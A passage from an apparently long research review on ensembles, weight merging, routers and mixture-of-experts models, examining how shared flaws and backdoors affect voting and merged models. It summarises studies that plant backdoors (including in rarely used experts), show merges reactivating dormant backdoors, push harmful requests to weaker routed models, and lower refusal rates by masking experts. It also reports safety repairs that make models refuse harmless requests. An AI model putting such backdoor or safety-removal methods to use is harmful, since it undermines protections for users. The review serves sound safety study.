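Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on mathematics problems, and 18 models on programming problems. A separate test used graduate-level science questions that the models had to answer in their own words.

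| Task | Questions | All models wrong | β | Best single model | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 330 | 17 | 0.052 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Code | 63 | 5 | 0.079 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
| Free-response science | 79 | 10 | 0.127 | 77% | 87.3% |

The counts are small, so the rates are uncertain, with 95% intervals of 3.0–8.1% for mathematics and 6.2–22.0% for science. The rates may also be somewhat too high, because a mistake in an answer key would make every model appear to fail that question.

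Chen also estimated the all-fail rate using only how often each pair of models fails together. For mathematics, a Gaussian copula (a standard statistical model) fitted to all the pairs predicted 0.023, less than half the observed 0.052. A simpler version of the copula gave the right rate for groups of two, but its predictions became steadily worse as the groups grew.

When Chen offered the same 79 science questions as multiple choice, every question got a correct answer from at least one model. Random guessing could produce this result even if the models knew no more, because fifty models guessing among four options would all miss a given question less than once in a million times. A lucky guess by one model raises the share of questions that at least one model gets right, but it doesn't help a vote, because the other models outvote it.

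The ceiling doesn't apply to systems that can produce an answer none of their members gave. Suppose three models each give the right option a probability of 40% and a wrong option 60%, and the wrong option is different for each model. Each model's preferred answer is wrong, so no vote or router can succeed. Averaging the probabilities produces the right answer, because the right option gets 40% and each wrong one gets 20%.

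### Why correlations between pairs are not enough

Pairwise correlation is the usual measure of how diverse a group of models is. Chen proved that for three or more models it can't determine the all-fail rate. A small example with two groups, each of three models A, B and C, shows why:

| | Wrong in group 1 | Wrong in group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Question 1 | A, B and C | none |
| Question 2 | A | A and B |
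| Question 3 | B | A and C |
| Question 4 | C | B and C |
| Each model wrong | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Each pair wrong together | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All three wrong | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Majority right | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |

In both groups, every model is wrong half the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. Yet the all-fail rate is 25% in group 1 and zero in group 2. Voting still does much better in group 1, despite the lower ceiling, because the errors there are concentrated on one question. A low all-fail rate makes it possible for a good router to do well, but it doesn't guarantee that voting will.

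Models can therefore disagree often and still share a blind spot. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) looks for one in nine models' answers to 2,005 questions about cancer treatment. The method adds models one at a time, each time choosing the one that correctly answers the most questions still unsolved. If the number of solved questions soon stops growing, the models may be near-copies of one another, but if they also disagree often, they share a blind spot.

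### When do more members help?

Condorcet assumed that voters are equally good, but real models often differ in quality. Chen tested voting in all 455 possible trios from a pool of 15 models. On average, the vote scored 10 points below the trio's best member on a hard test and 2 points below on an easier one, because two weaker models can outvote a stronger one. Among models of similar quality, a vote of three different models beat three attempts by the best model, but only by about 2.7 points. Someone who knows which model is best may therefore do better to use it alone, while voting is more useful when nobody knows which member is flawed.

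Whether extra members help also depends on the scoring rule. A loss measures how bad a prediction is, and it is convex if the loss of an average of predictions is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and the logarithmic score commonly used to train language models are convex, but right-or-wrong scoring, which gives a loss of 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, is not. If the correct answer is yes and two models give it 90% and 0%, only one of them is wrong, so their average loss is 0.5. Their average prediction of 45% is also wrong, so its loss is 1.

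Mattei and Garreau (2023), in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?*, give a short proof that if the loss is convex and the members are exchangeable, adding members to an average never raises its expected loss. Exchangeable roughly means that there is no reason to expect any one member to be better than another. The mean of K predictions equals the average of the K smaller means obtained by leaving out each prediction in turn. By convexity, the loss of the full mean is at most the average loss of the smaller ones. Since the members are exchangeable, the smaller means all have the same expected loss, so the full group's expected loss is no higher than that of a group with one fewer member.

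A flawed member can still do harm. Suppose the true value is 1, two models predict 0.9 and a flawed one predicts 0. The mean is 0.6, with a squared error of 0.16. Leaving out one model at random raises the average squared error to 0.205, as the proof requires, but leaving out the flawed one lowers the error to 0.01. Adding an exact copy of a member can also do harm, because it doubles that member's weight without adding information.

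Mattei and Garreau proved that, for right-or-wrong scoring and under some technical conditions, large groups keep improving as they grow on questions where the average prediction favours the right answer, and keep getting worse where it gives the right answer the lowest score. Condorcet's condition therefore has to hold for each question, not just on average. Suppose voters are right 90% of the time on easy questions and 40% of the time on hard ones, on a test with equal numbers of each. One voter scores 65%, three score 66.2%, five score 65.4% and eleven score 62.3%. Eleven voters get almost all of the easy questions right but only 25% of the hard ones.

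The same split appeared when Mattei and Garreau used an ensemble of neural networks to tell melanomas from harmless skin lesions. As the ensemble grew, its accuracy rose on the images that a very large ensemble would get right and fell on the others. Accuracy over all the images showed no clear trend. The logarithmic loss, which is convex, improved on both groups.

### A backdoor in one member or in most of them

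Suppose five models each give an unsafe answer on 1% of inputs, and an attacker gives some of them a backdoor with the same trigger. On inputs that contain the trigger, the backdoored models always give the same unsafe answer, while the others still fail independently 1% of the time. To be cautious, assume all unsafe answers count as votes for the same outcome.

| Members with the backdoor | Unsafe rate of the majority vote | Mean of the members' rates |
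|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001% | 1% |
| 1 | 0.06% | 20.8% |
| 2 | 3.0% | 40.6% |
| 3 | 100% | 60.4% |

When one of the five voting models is backdoored, the vote is still safer than any good model alone. When three are, the backdoor takes full effect, and the vote does worse than picking one of the five at random. Which pattern a vote follows therefore depends on how many models share the flaw.

An attacker may be able to compromise three models without breaking into each one separately. Models fine-tuned from the same ancestor can inherit its backdoor, and poisoned documents on the public web could end up in several developers' training data. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* points out that a failure shared by all the agents looks to an operator like successful confirmation. It recommends treating unanimous agreement in new or ambiguous situations as a possible warning sign.

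Majority voting produces somewhat fewer wrong answers when the models' responses share less structure. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' responses to open-ended prompts by measuring how much better two responses compress together than apart. After correcting for the responses' length and characters, they found that models with less shared structure chose the same wrong answer less often on ten unrelated benchmarks. The relationship was modest, but differences in the responses' meaning predicted no further reduction. Under a majority vote, groups of five models chosen for this diversity gave about one in ten fewer wrong answers than groups of similar ability.

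## What happens to a flaw when weights are averaged?

The builder of a merged model combines its members' weights once, and every answer then comes from the mixture, so no separate members remain to outvote a flawed one. The effect on a flaw depends on how much of the weight the flawed model has, whether the other members share its flaw, and what the builder tunes the merge for. Two papers from 2024 are therefore compatible even though they gave opposite accounts of this effect. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) subtitled *Model Merging and Safety Alignment* "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", while Arora, He and colleagues (2024) found in *Here's a Free Lunch* that averaging a backdoored model with others removes most of the backdoor's effect.

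### Task vectors

The simplest merge of n models gives each an equal share of 1/n. Researchers often describe merging in terms of changes to the common ancestor, or base model, instead. A task vector is the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of the base:

τᵢ = wᵢ − w₀

The builder adds a multiple of each task vector to the base:

w = w₀ + λ₁τ₁ + λ₂τ₂ + … + λₙτₙ

Suppose one weight is 2 in the base and 3 and 6 in two fine-tuned models. The task vectors contain the differences from the base, 1 and 4. Adding half of each to the base gives 4.5, which is also the average of 3 and 6. Adding scaled task vectors is equivalent to taking a weighted average of the fine-tuned models whenever the λs add up to one, because the base then cancels out. But a builder can also choose λs that don't add up to one, for example by adding every task vector in full or subtracting a task vector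 to remove a behaviour.

Several popular methods alter the task vectors before combining them. TIES drops the smallest changes and resolves conflicts where two vectors would change the same weight in opposite directions. DARE drops changes at random and scales up the rest. SLERP combines two models along an arc instead of a straight line.

### When do averaged weights act like averaged outputs?

Let f be the raw score that a model gives to one answer on one input. If fine-tuning has changed the weights only a little, a first-order expansion is a good approximation:

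f(w₀ + τ) ≈ f(w₀) + g·τ

Here g is the gradient, which lists how fast the score changes with each weight. The product g·τ multiplies each of these rates by the change in that weight and adds up the results. The right-hand side is linear in τ, so if the λs add up to one,

f(w₀ + λ₁τ₁ + … + λₙτₙ) ≈ λ₁f(w₁) + … + λₙf(wₙ)

The merged model then gives roughly the weighted average of its members' scores. Since raw scores have no limits, a flawed member with an extreme score can still determine the answer.

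The approximation gets worse as the models move apart. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameters to Feature Space*, bound the gap between the merged model's output and the averaged outputs of two members with shares α and 1 − α:

gap ≤ α(1 − α) H d² / 2

where d is the distance between the two sets of weights and H is the largest curvature between them, meaning how quickly the gradient itself changes. A model with a single weight w and output w² shows the effect of distance. If two members have weights 0 and 2, the averaged weight is 1 and gives an output of 1, while the average of the outputs 0 and 4 is 2. If the weights are 0.9 and 1.1, the two results are 1 and 1.01. The distance is a tenth of what it was and the gap is a hundredth.

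Averaging can do much more damage when the models have no common ancestor. For example, a network with two hidden units might output (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂)x. In one copy, u₁ and v₁ are 1 and the other weights are 0. In a second copy, u₂ and v₂ are 1 and the others are 0. Both copies output x, but they use different units to do it, so averaging their weights sets all four to one half and the output falls to 0.5x. Models fine-tuned from one base mostly avoid this problem because each unit starts out with the same role in all of them.

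How far real merges are from simple averaging is a question for experiments. Jeong, Suzuki and Matsuo (2026), in *SLIM*, merged eight experts, including one for safety, on each of two base models, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They scored each merge by its average over five areas: following instructions, mathematics, coding, translation and safety. Their prediction of the score M can be written as

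M = Σ λᵢMᵢ + Σ 4λᵢλⱼ (Mᵢⱼ − (Mᵢ + Mⱼ)/2)

where Mᵢ is the score of expert i alone, Mᵢⱼ is the score of an equal merge of experts i and j, and the second sum runs over all pairs. The first sum is the averaging pattern. The second corrects it by how much each pair did better or worse than the mean of its two members.

The formula needs only 36 measurements, one for each of the eight experts and each of their 28 pairs. Jeong and colleagues tested it on 150 mixtures of all eight experts, and it was off by an average of 1.9 points for Gemma and 1.1 for Llama. It was less reliable for individual areas. For Gemma's mathematics scores, the predicted ranking of the mixtures had a slight negative correlation with the real one. A formula that accurately predicts a merge's overall score may therefore still mispredict its safety.

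### The two results from 2024

Hammoud and colleagues merged pairs of models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each pair had a general model trained to refuse harmful requests and an expert that refused less often. One expert, MAmmoTH, specialised in science and mathematics, and the other, OpenBioLLM, in biology and medicine. The alignment score is the share of safe responses to 1,733 unsafe prompts, as judged by another model.

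| Alignment score | Mistral and MAmmoTH | Llama and OpenBioLLM |
|---|---|---|
| Safer parent | 91.5 | 97.9 |
| Less safe parent | 64.8 | 48.3 |
| Mean of the parents | 78.2 | 73.1 |
| Four ordinary merges | 72.5–75.1 | 82.3–92.6 |
| Evolutionary search for domain skill alone | 60.6–71.9 | 79.8–86.0 |
| Evolutionary search with added safety data | 77.6–78.3 | 90.7–96.1 |

The ordinary merges in the table come from three manual searches over settings, using TIES, DARE-TIES (which combines DARE and TIES) and SLERP, and from LM-Cocktail, which sets each parent's share with a simple formula. For the first pair, these merges were less safe than the parents' mean, but closer to it than to the less safe parent. For the second pair, they were much safer than the parents' mean. Neither result fits the weakest-link pattern that the subtitle suggests. Only the evolutionary search, which repeatedly varied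 the merge and kept the versions with the most domain skill, made merges of the first pair less safe than either parent, with scores of about 61 for two of the three methods.

Arora and colleagues mostly worked with BERT, a small language model from 2018, which they fine-tuned to label sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They made five backdoored models, each with its own trigger, and one clean model. An attack succeeds when the model labels a positive sentence containing the trigger as negative. Even the clean model makes this mistake on 18% of such sentences, so that is about the lowest success rate one can hope for. The figures below are averages over the five triggers.

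| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| One backdoored model | 95% |
| One backdoored and one clean model, averaged | 51% |
| Five backdoored models, averaged | 26% |
| Five backdoored models and one clean model, averaged | 23% |
| One clean model | 18% |

Accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at about 93%. The six models' mean attack success rate is about 31%, assuming that those with a different trigger or none react as the clean model does, so the merge of all six fell between the averaging pattern and the safest-member pattern. Averaging was similarly effective on three other tasks. Attack success fell from 91% to 3% in sorting news articles (clean model: 2%), from 99% to 27% in matching questions with answers (clean model: 15%), and from 97% to 51% in detecting offensive posts (clean model: 42%). The merging method made little difference. On the film reviews, plain averaging, TIES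 and a third method all gave attack success rates between 22.8% and 23.5%.

### The flawed model's share

Arora and colleagues also averaged a backdoored film-review model with one, two or three clean models they had trained on other collections of reviews. With one clean model, about half of the attacks still worked. The table gives the results for one of the five triggers. Its last column shows what simple averaging of the attack success rates would give, assuming each clean model has a rate of 8.6%, as the clean film-review model did for this trigger.

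| Clean models added | Attack success rate of the merge | Mean of the members' rates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78–99.5%, depending on the partner | 54% |
| 2 | 22–54% | 39% |
| 3 | 13% | 31% |

As clean models are added, the merged model's attack success rate goes from well above the mean of its members' rates to well below it. Averaging the models' scores can produce this pattern. Suppose that, on a triggered input, the backdoored model's raw score for the attacker's answer is 5 points higher than for the right one, while each clean model's is 2 points lower. With one clean model, the attacker's answer leads by an average of (5 − 2)/2 = 1.5 points. With two, the lead is a third of a point, and with three it is −0.25. The attack therefore succeeds on this input with one or two clean models and fails with three. The leads vary between inputs, so the success rate over a whole test falls steeply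 but not all at once.

Someone who tested the film-review backdoor with only one clean partner would have concluded that merging hardly helps. The threshold probably varies with the backdoor and the partners, so three clean models is not a general rule. *Towards Merging-Conditional Backdoor Un-alignment Against Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes safety as a region in the space of possible weights, which is also consistent with a threshold. A merge shifts the weights, and if they cross the region's boundary, the merge can activate a dormant backdoor.

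The number of members is only a rough guide to the flawed model's share. Longer training tends to move the weights further from the base, so the task vector is larger and has more influence at the same λ. This may explain why, when Arora and colleagues trained the backdoored model for nine passes over the data and its clean partner for three, the attack still succeeded 67% of the time, far more often than with other combinations of training times. In merges of all six models, differences in training time mattered much less.

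Adding members also dilutes a flaw only if the λs shrink as the group grows. If the λs must add up to one, eight equal members get 0.125 each. Jeong and colleagues found that searches without this restriction chose λs that added up to between 2.5 and 3.75, or about 0.3 to 0.5 per expert on average. On Llama, these merges scored higher on the tests used for selection than merges whose λs added up to one. A builder who follows the scores may therefore give a flawed expert several times the influence that its share of the group suggests.

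In *Backdoor Vectors*, Pawlak, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of the coefficient in image classifiers. They subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of a backdoored one to get a task vector for the backdoor alone, then added multiples of it to the clean model. As the multiple grew, attack success rose sharply while accuracy on ordinary images hardly changed. Tests on ordinary images therefore can't show whether a merge is above or below the threshold.

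### Safety between a base model and its tuned version

Averaging can dilute good behaviour in the same way. Companies usually release a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and a tuned version that also follows instructions and avoids harmful output. In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) merged the two in steps of 10%. This made the tuned models less overconfident, as intended. They also measured the effect on safety, using ToxiGen to test for toxicity. A higher ToxiGen score means a safer model.

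| Share of the tuned model | Gemma-3-12B, toxicity test | Gemma-3-12B, following instructions | Qwen2.5-7B, toxicity test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.2 | 19.4 | 60.3 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 47.5 | 58.5 |
| 80% | 58.1 | 67.1 | 58.0 |
| 90% | 58.2 | – | 58.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 77.1 | 82.8 |

Halfway along the path from the base model to the tuned one, Gemma had gained about half of the tuned model's advantage in following instructions and almost none of its advantage in safety. At 80%, it had gained 83% of the instruction-following advantage and 34% of the safety advantage. Most of the safety gain came in the last tenth of the path, and for Qwen all of it did. A builder who judged these merges by how well they followed instructions would have seen steady progress and missed the loss of safety. Up to the halfway mark, the Gemma merges' safety scores stayed within a tenth of a point of the base model's.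 The test may be unable to detect small improvements, so safety could actually rise somewhat more gradually than the scores suggest.

Hu and colleagues argue that no merge of this kind is less safe than the base model, which anyone can already download. Their figures for Qwen don't quite support this, because every merge scored between 1 and 2.5 points below the base. That difference is small, but for most purposes the merge should be compared with the tuned model instead. Replacing the tuned model with a merge loses more than 23 points on this test for either family, unless the share of the base is below 10%.

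Averaging a safe model with its own fine-tuned version can often undo much of the harm that fine-tuning did to its safety. Fine-tuning a safe model on harmless material, such as medical conversations or code, often makes it answer more harmful requests. In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) averaged such models with the versions from before fine-tuning, using three model families and four tasks. Fine-tuning raised the share of harmful answers in every case. Merging often brought it back close to the original level while keeping the gains on the task, and the trade-off between safety and task performance was smooth. The method needed no safety data, since the researchers chose how much weight to give each model by task performance alone.

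Distance may explain why the path was smooth for Farn and colleagues and abrupt for Hu and colleagues. Farn and colleagues trained for at most 500 steps in most cases, with a method that makes only limited changes to the weights, so the first-order approximation was more likely to hold. Turning a base model into a finished assistant takes far more training. The two groups also used different tests, and nobody seems to have run both kinds of merge on the same test.

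### Whether the flaws coincide

In the most surprising result from Arora and colleagues, adding a clean model to a merge of five backdoored models lowered attack success by only about 2.5 points. Each of the five had a different trigger, so for any one trigger, the other four were effectively clean. If all five had shared a trigger, no model in the merge would have diluted it.

Flaws can add up even when they are not identical. When Pawlak and colleagues added the task vector of a second backdoor to a model, the first backdoor often became more effective. This effect was strong when the backdoors differed only in the randomness used to create them or in where the trigger appeared in the image, and weaker when they targeted different labels or came from different tasks. The number of flawed models in a merge is therefore not enough to predict the outcome, because two related backdoors can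 together cross the threshold that neither would reach alone.

The same reasoning helps reconcile the two 2024 papers. Averaging weakens whatever only one member has. In Arora and colleagues' experiments, that was the backdoor. In Hammoud and colleagues' experiments, only one of the two members reliably refused harmful requests, so averaging weakened the refusals. Whether the refusals survive depends on how strong they are compared with the expert's readiness to answer. This could explain why the Llama pair stayed safe and the Mistral pair didn't, although Hammoud and colleagues did not test it.

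Arora and colleagues also studied backdoors not designed to survive a merge. Zhu and colleagues list several later studies in which a single contributed model was enough to give the merged model a working backdoor. Averaging with a few unrelated models is still an easy way to weaken an ordinary backdoor, but it protects much less against an attacker who expects it.

### What the merge is tuned for

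When Hammoud and colleagues ran an evolutionary search for domain skill alone, nothing in the target penalised the loss of refusals. With both TIES and DARE-TIES, the resulting merges of the first pair of models scored 11 or 12 points lower on alignment than those from the manual search. The effect was larger with a third model. The three parents scored 91.6, 80.0 and 65.0 on alignment, while the merges tuned for domain skill scored 49.1 and 48.3, about 16 points below the worst parent.

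The loss of safety did not come with a gain in skill. For the first pair, the TIES merge tuned for domain skill scored 52.0% on science and mathematics questions, while the manual search reached 53.7%. Adding safety data to the search raised the score to 54.2% and alignment from 61.6 to 78.1. Hammoud and colleagues suggest that the extra data kept the search from settling on a poor solution.

To make the safety data, they had an uncensored model write harmful questions and put these to all the members. They kept the questions that at least one member refused, each with one of the refusals as the model answer. The experts wrote and answered the questions for the domain data. The search then minimised

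L = L(safety) + α L(domain)

where each L measures how badly the merged model predicts the answers in one of the two sets. With α = 0.3, the Llama pair reached an alignment of 96.0 and an accuracy of 73.6% in biology. With α = 1, alignment fell to 88.9 and accuracy didn't improve. The method needs little data: 200 questions of each kind gave 95.6, almost as much as 1,000. But it can only select and strengthen refusals that some member already produces. If no member is safe, there is nothing to select.

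The choice of domain questions also affects alignment. When Hammoud and colleagues replaced the questions written by the expert models with real ones from medical and biology tests, the search for domain skill alone gave an alignment score of 89.7 instead of 79.8. The switch made almost no difference when safety data was included, so safety data also protects a merge's alignment against a poor choice of domain questions.

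### Protecting safety in other ways

A builder can also work on the task vectors themselves. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Yang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve ways of merging models trained to be helpful, honest or harmless with three ways of training one model on all the data together. Merging generally did better, but errors from the training data built up as more models were merged. The paper's own method therefore gives more influence to the few unusually large changes in each layer, which the researchers believe carry the real effect of the training, and filters out the small ones. It gained 1–3% over the other merging methods and 2–5% over training on mixed data. These gains are modest, and because they are averaged across the three qualities, they could hide a loss in harmlessness.

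Another option is to subtract the flaw. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes subtracting a task vector for toxic language or other harmful content from a model, and reports that this leaves the model's general language ability intact. Pawlak and colleagues used the similarity between backdoors to weaken ones they knew nothing about. They made a simple backdoor of their own, computed its task vector and subtracted it from the merged model. Zhu and colleagues instead trained a model to give correct answers on manipulated inputs and merged it with the suspect model, so they didn't have to find out which member was backdoored.

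Such repairs can make a model much less useful. *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested SafeLoRA, a method that adjusts the changes from fine-tuning so that they point in a direction associated with safety. On a Llama model, the share of harmful requests that the model answered fell from 38.3% to 20.3%, still far above the 5.8% before fine-tuning. The model also refused 43.7% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, up from 11.1%. On a Mistral model, the same setting left the share of harmful requests answered slightly higher, at 72.4% compared with 69.6%. A stricter setting reduced it from 77.5% to 50.4% in a separate run.

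Because of this side effect, a safety score based only on refusals of harmful requests can rate a merge higher for refusing too much. Jeong and colleagues used such a score in their tuning target, and their method put most of the weight on the instruction and safety experts. They checked the result by also penalising refusals of harmless requests. On Llama, where the method's lead on new tests depended on its safety score, the method kept its rank among those with the same number of measurements.

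## Can a few experts decide a mixture-of-experts model's safety?

A merged model uses every member's weights for every answer, so averaging can dilute a flaw. A mixture-of-experts model keeps its experts separate, and a router picks a few of them for each token. A flawed expert can therefore have a large effect on some inputs and none on others. Meng, Hindriks and colleagues (2026) note in *SEAL* that widely used open models such as gpt-oss, Llama 4 and Qwen3.5 have this design.

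An expert here is a small network inside one layer of the model. It can't answer a question alone, and its function emerges from training.

### One token through one layer

In an ordinary language model, each layer contains one feed-forward network that every token passes through. A mixture-of-experts layer replaces it with several such networks, the experts. Marbut, Wheeler and Olson (2026), in *Decomposing Refusal Steering in Mixture-of-Experts Models*, set out the steps. Let x be the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches the experts. The router multiplies x by a matrix of its own weights, which gives a score rᵢ for each expert i. It then turns the scores into probabilities:

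pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂) + … + exp(rₙ))

The layer runs only the k experts with the highest probabilities and adds up their outputs, each multiplied by that expert's probability. Many models first rescale the k probabilities to add up to one. The layer then adds this weighted sum to x and passes the result on.

Suppose a layer has four experts and k = 2. Real outputs are long lists of numbers, but here each is a single number.

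| Expert | Score | Probability | Weight after selection | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 64.4% | 73.1% | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 23.7% | 26.9% | −2 |
| 3 | 0 | 8.7% | 0 | (would be 1,000) |
| 4 | −1 | 3.2% | 0 | (would be 1) |

The combined output is 0.731 × 4 + 0.269 × (−2), or about 2.4. Expert 3 is badly flawed, but the layer doesn't run it for this token. If the layer had averaged all four experts' outputs, weighted by probability, the result would have been about 89.

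For another token, expert 3 might score 1.5. It would then displace expert 2 and get a weight of 37.8%, and if the outputs were otherwise the same, the total would jump to about 380. The router selects experts before the layer averages their outputs, so a small change in a score can raise an expert's weight from zero to a large share.

Real models have many of these layers. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from 2025, has 48, each with 128 experts and k = 8. Each token passes through 384 of the 6,144 experts, so a single expert's output is usually a small part of the whole.

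### Ordinary traffic and chosen inputs

A flawed expert raises the average unsafe rate over ordinary traffic in proportion to how often the router picks it, so a rarely used one has little effect on the average. It can still make every answer unsafe on the requests that reach it, much as a backdoor does on inputs that contain its trigger.

An attacker can exploit experts that a model rarely uses for a given task. *BadMoE* (2025) planted backdoors in such experts and used triggers to activate them. The model's ordinary behaviour stayed intact.

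### Routers that choose among whole models

The same reasoning applies when a router sends each request to one of several complete models. The system's unsafe rate is

u = s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ

where sᵢ is the share of requests that model i receives and uᵢ is its unsafe rate on those requests. If the router ignores the content of the requests, this is simply a weighted average of the models' usual rates. But most routers choose by content, and one model may get nearly all the dangerous requests.

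Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025), in *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, gave 50 harmful requests to routers that chose between GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. When the requests were in plain text, Mistral-7B complied with all of them and GPT-4o with none, so the system's unsafe rate equaled the share of requests routed to Mistral-7B.

| Router | Sent to GPT-4o | System's unsafe rate |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | 4% | 96% |
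| BERT classifier | 8% | 92% |
| Language-model classifier | 48% | 52% |
| Random choice | 50% | 50% |

Two of the three trained routers came close to the weakest-link pattern, and none did better than choosing at random. They were trained on people's votes on which model gave the better answer, to save money on easy requests. The matrix-factorisation router sent even the simplest sums to GPT-4o. Both models are now old, but training a router on quality and cost still doesn't reward it for sending harmful requests to the safer model. *RerouteGuard* (2026) found that an attacker can also push requests towards the weaker model.

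A company can instead try to route messages to a safer model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, GPT-5's router chose between a fast model and a reasoning model based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools and the user's stated wishes. OpenAI then announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, would go to a reasoning model because such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. In September 2025, the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, confirmed that tests had begun and that the system switched models message by message (quoted in Willison, 2025). This routing aims for the safest-member pattern, but it can work only for messages that the router classifies correctly.

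*False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) compares a router with always using one good model. The router lowers the unsafe rate by ρε, where ρ is the share of requests it sends elsewhere and ε is the drop in the unsafe rate on those requests. If a router redirects 20% of requests and lowers their unsafe rate from 10% to 5%, the overall rate falls by one percentage point.

The test used 393 harmful requests, covering types of harm absent from the router's training data. The figures for two and five models are averages over 200 random pools.

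| Models to choose from | One model, chosen in advance | Router | One model, chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.0% | 22.3% | 18.7% |
| 5 | 16.2% | 13.9% | 6.5% |
| 44 | 11.3% | 8.2% | 0% |

The router helped a little on average, but the median gain was zero. In 82–91% of cases it sent every new request to the model a sensible operator would have picked anyway. The hindsight column makes routers look worse than they are, since nobody can choose a model by its results on future requests. Picking the safest model also has a drawback, because the one with the lowest unsafe rate among the 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

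### Missing good experts and active bad ones

"Safety depends on a few experts" can mean that the model becomes unsafe without a few good experts, or that a few bad experts cause harm when active. If the model needs certain experts to refuse, it is fragile, and its developers should protect those experts or spread their work across more of the model. If the harm comes from a few bad experts, retraining or removing them may be enough.

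*Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) uses the second possibility by moving hazardous knowledge into experts that a developer can remove. On Qwen3.5, this reduced the score on a multiple-choice test of hazardous biological knowledge from 83.2 to 32.4, where guessing would give about 25. General knowledge, measured by the MMLU test, fell from 82.4 to 77.2. RMU, an older method that doesn't rely on removable experts, left more of the hazardous knowledge (44.1) but did not reduce general knowledge. On Gemma 4, RMU did slightly better on both tests, so removing experts is not clearly the better method.

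### Which experts does a refusal need?

*SAFEx* (2025) looked for experts that a model needs to stay safe. The researchers counted how often the router chose each expert for three groups of requests: harmful requests in plain form, the same requests disguised as jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), and harmless requests. Because these counts vary with the sample, the researchers repeated them on several random samples and kept only the experts that ranked near the top every time.

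Experts that ranked near the top for both plain and disguised harmful requests presumably help to recognise harmful content. The models usually refused the plain requests, so the researchers attributed refusal to the experts that ranked near the top only for those. They then masked this second group by setting its router scores to minus infinity, so the router could never choose it.

| Model | Experts masked | Refusal rate before | Refusal rate after | Refusal rate under jailbreaks, nothing masked |
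|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeek-MoE-16B | 5 | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 2 | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

For Qwen3, masking 12 experts, or 0.2% of the total, lowered the refusal rate by 22 percentage points. The choice of experts mattered. Without repeated sampling, the method picked 15 experts, and masking them lowered the rate by only 7 points. With the 12 experts masked, the model still refused more than 70% of harmful requests, so those experts can't be the only source of its refusals.

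Masking experts may also damage a model's general abilities. In *RASET*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the SAFEx method to five models, and the models' average MMLU score fell from 69.9% to 45.4%. Many of the masked models' harmful answers were garbled or off topic. Some of the lost refusals could therefore be due to a general decline in ability.

### Routing follows the topic

If a model refused by sending harmful requests to special experts, its routing should differ between refusing and complying. Zhang and colleagues tested this by making models process the same harmful request followed by either a refusal or a compliant answer. They also added a refusal-inducing prefix to harmless tasks. In each layer, they compared the eight experts with the most weight.

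| What they compared | Experts in common, out of 8 |
|---|---|
| Refusing and complying with the same harmful request (three models) | 7.2–7.9 |
| Refusals of different harmful requests (three models) | 5.3–6.7 |
| Coding tasks with and without the refusal prefix | 7.0 |
| Translation tasks with and without the refusal prefix | 7.7 |
| Coding and translation tasks, both with the prefix | 2.9 |

The routing changed far more with the topic than with whether the model complied or refused. A further test compared harmful requests with harmless rewrites that used nearly the same wording. The routing differed a little under half as much within these pairs as between random pairs of requests, so intent does have some effect. *RARE* (2026) reports the same pattern, but its tests are so similar that it adds little independent evidence.

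These findings cast doubt on the idea that the router detects danger, but they don't rule out that a few experts matter a great deal. For Qwen3, an average of 7.2 experts in common per layer still allows about 39 differences across its 48 layers, more than three times the 12 experts in the SAFEx test. An expert can also be essential to refusing harmful requests even if it handles harmless ones on the same topic. However, some of the experts SAFEx selected may have more to do with wording than with safety, because disguising a request changes its wording as well as the model's response.

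Marbut and colleagues suppressed refusals by measuring how a model's internal activity differs between harmful and harmless requests, then subtracting that difference. When they took the difference from a single expert's output and searched for the best place to intervene, they achieved on average 78% of the effect of using a whole layer's output. The figure was 54% when they had to intervene at the same place as the whole-layer method. Refusal therefore seems to be spread unevenly over many experts and layers.

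Marbut and colleagues also checked whether routing counts identify the experts useful for this purpose. Experts that the router used much more, or much less, for harmful requests did better than randomly chosen ones in gpt-oss-20b, but not in Mixtral or the small open model OLMoE. Part of the refusal mechanism may lie outside the experts. When the prompt contained safety instructions, interventions on the experts at the fixed place recovered only 46% of the whole-layer effect, compared with 76% without them. Marbut and colleagues suggest that attention, the part of a layer that draws on earlier text, handles refusals that come from such instructions.

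### Few large experts or many small ones

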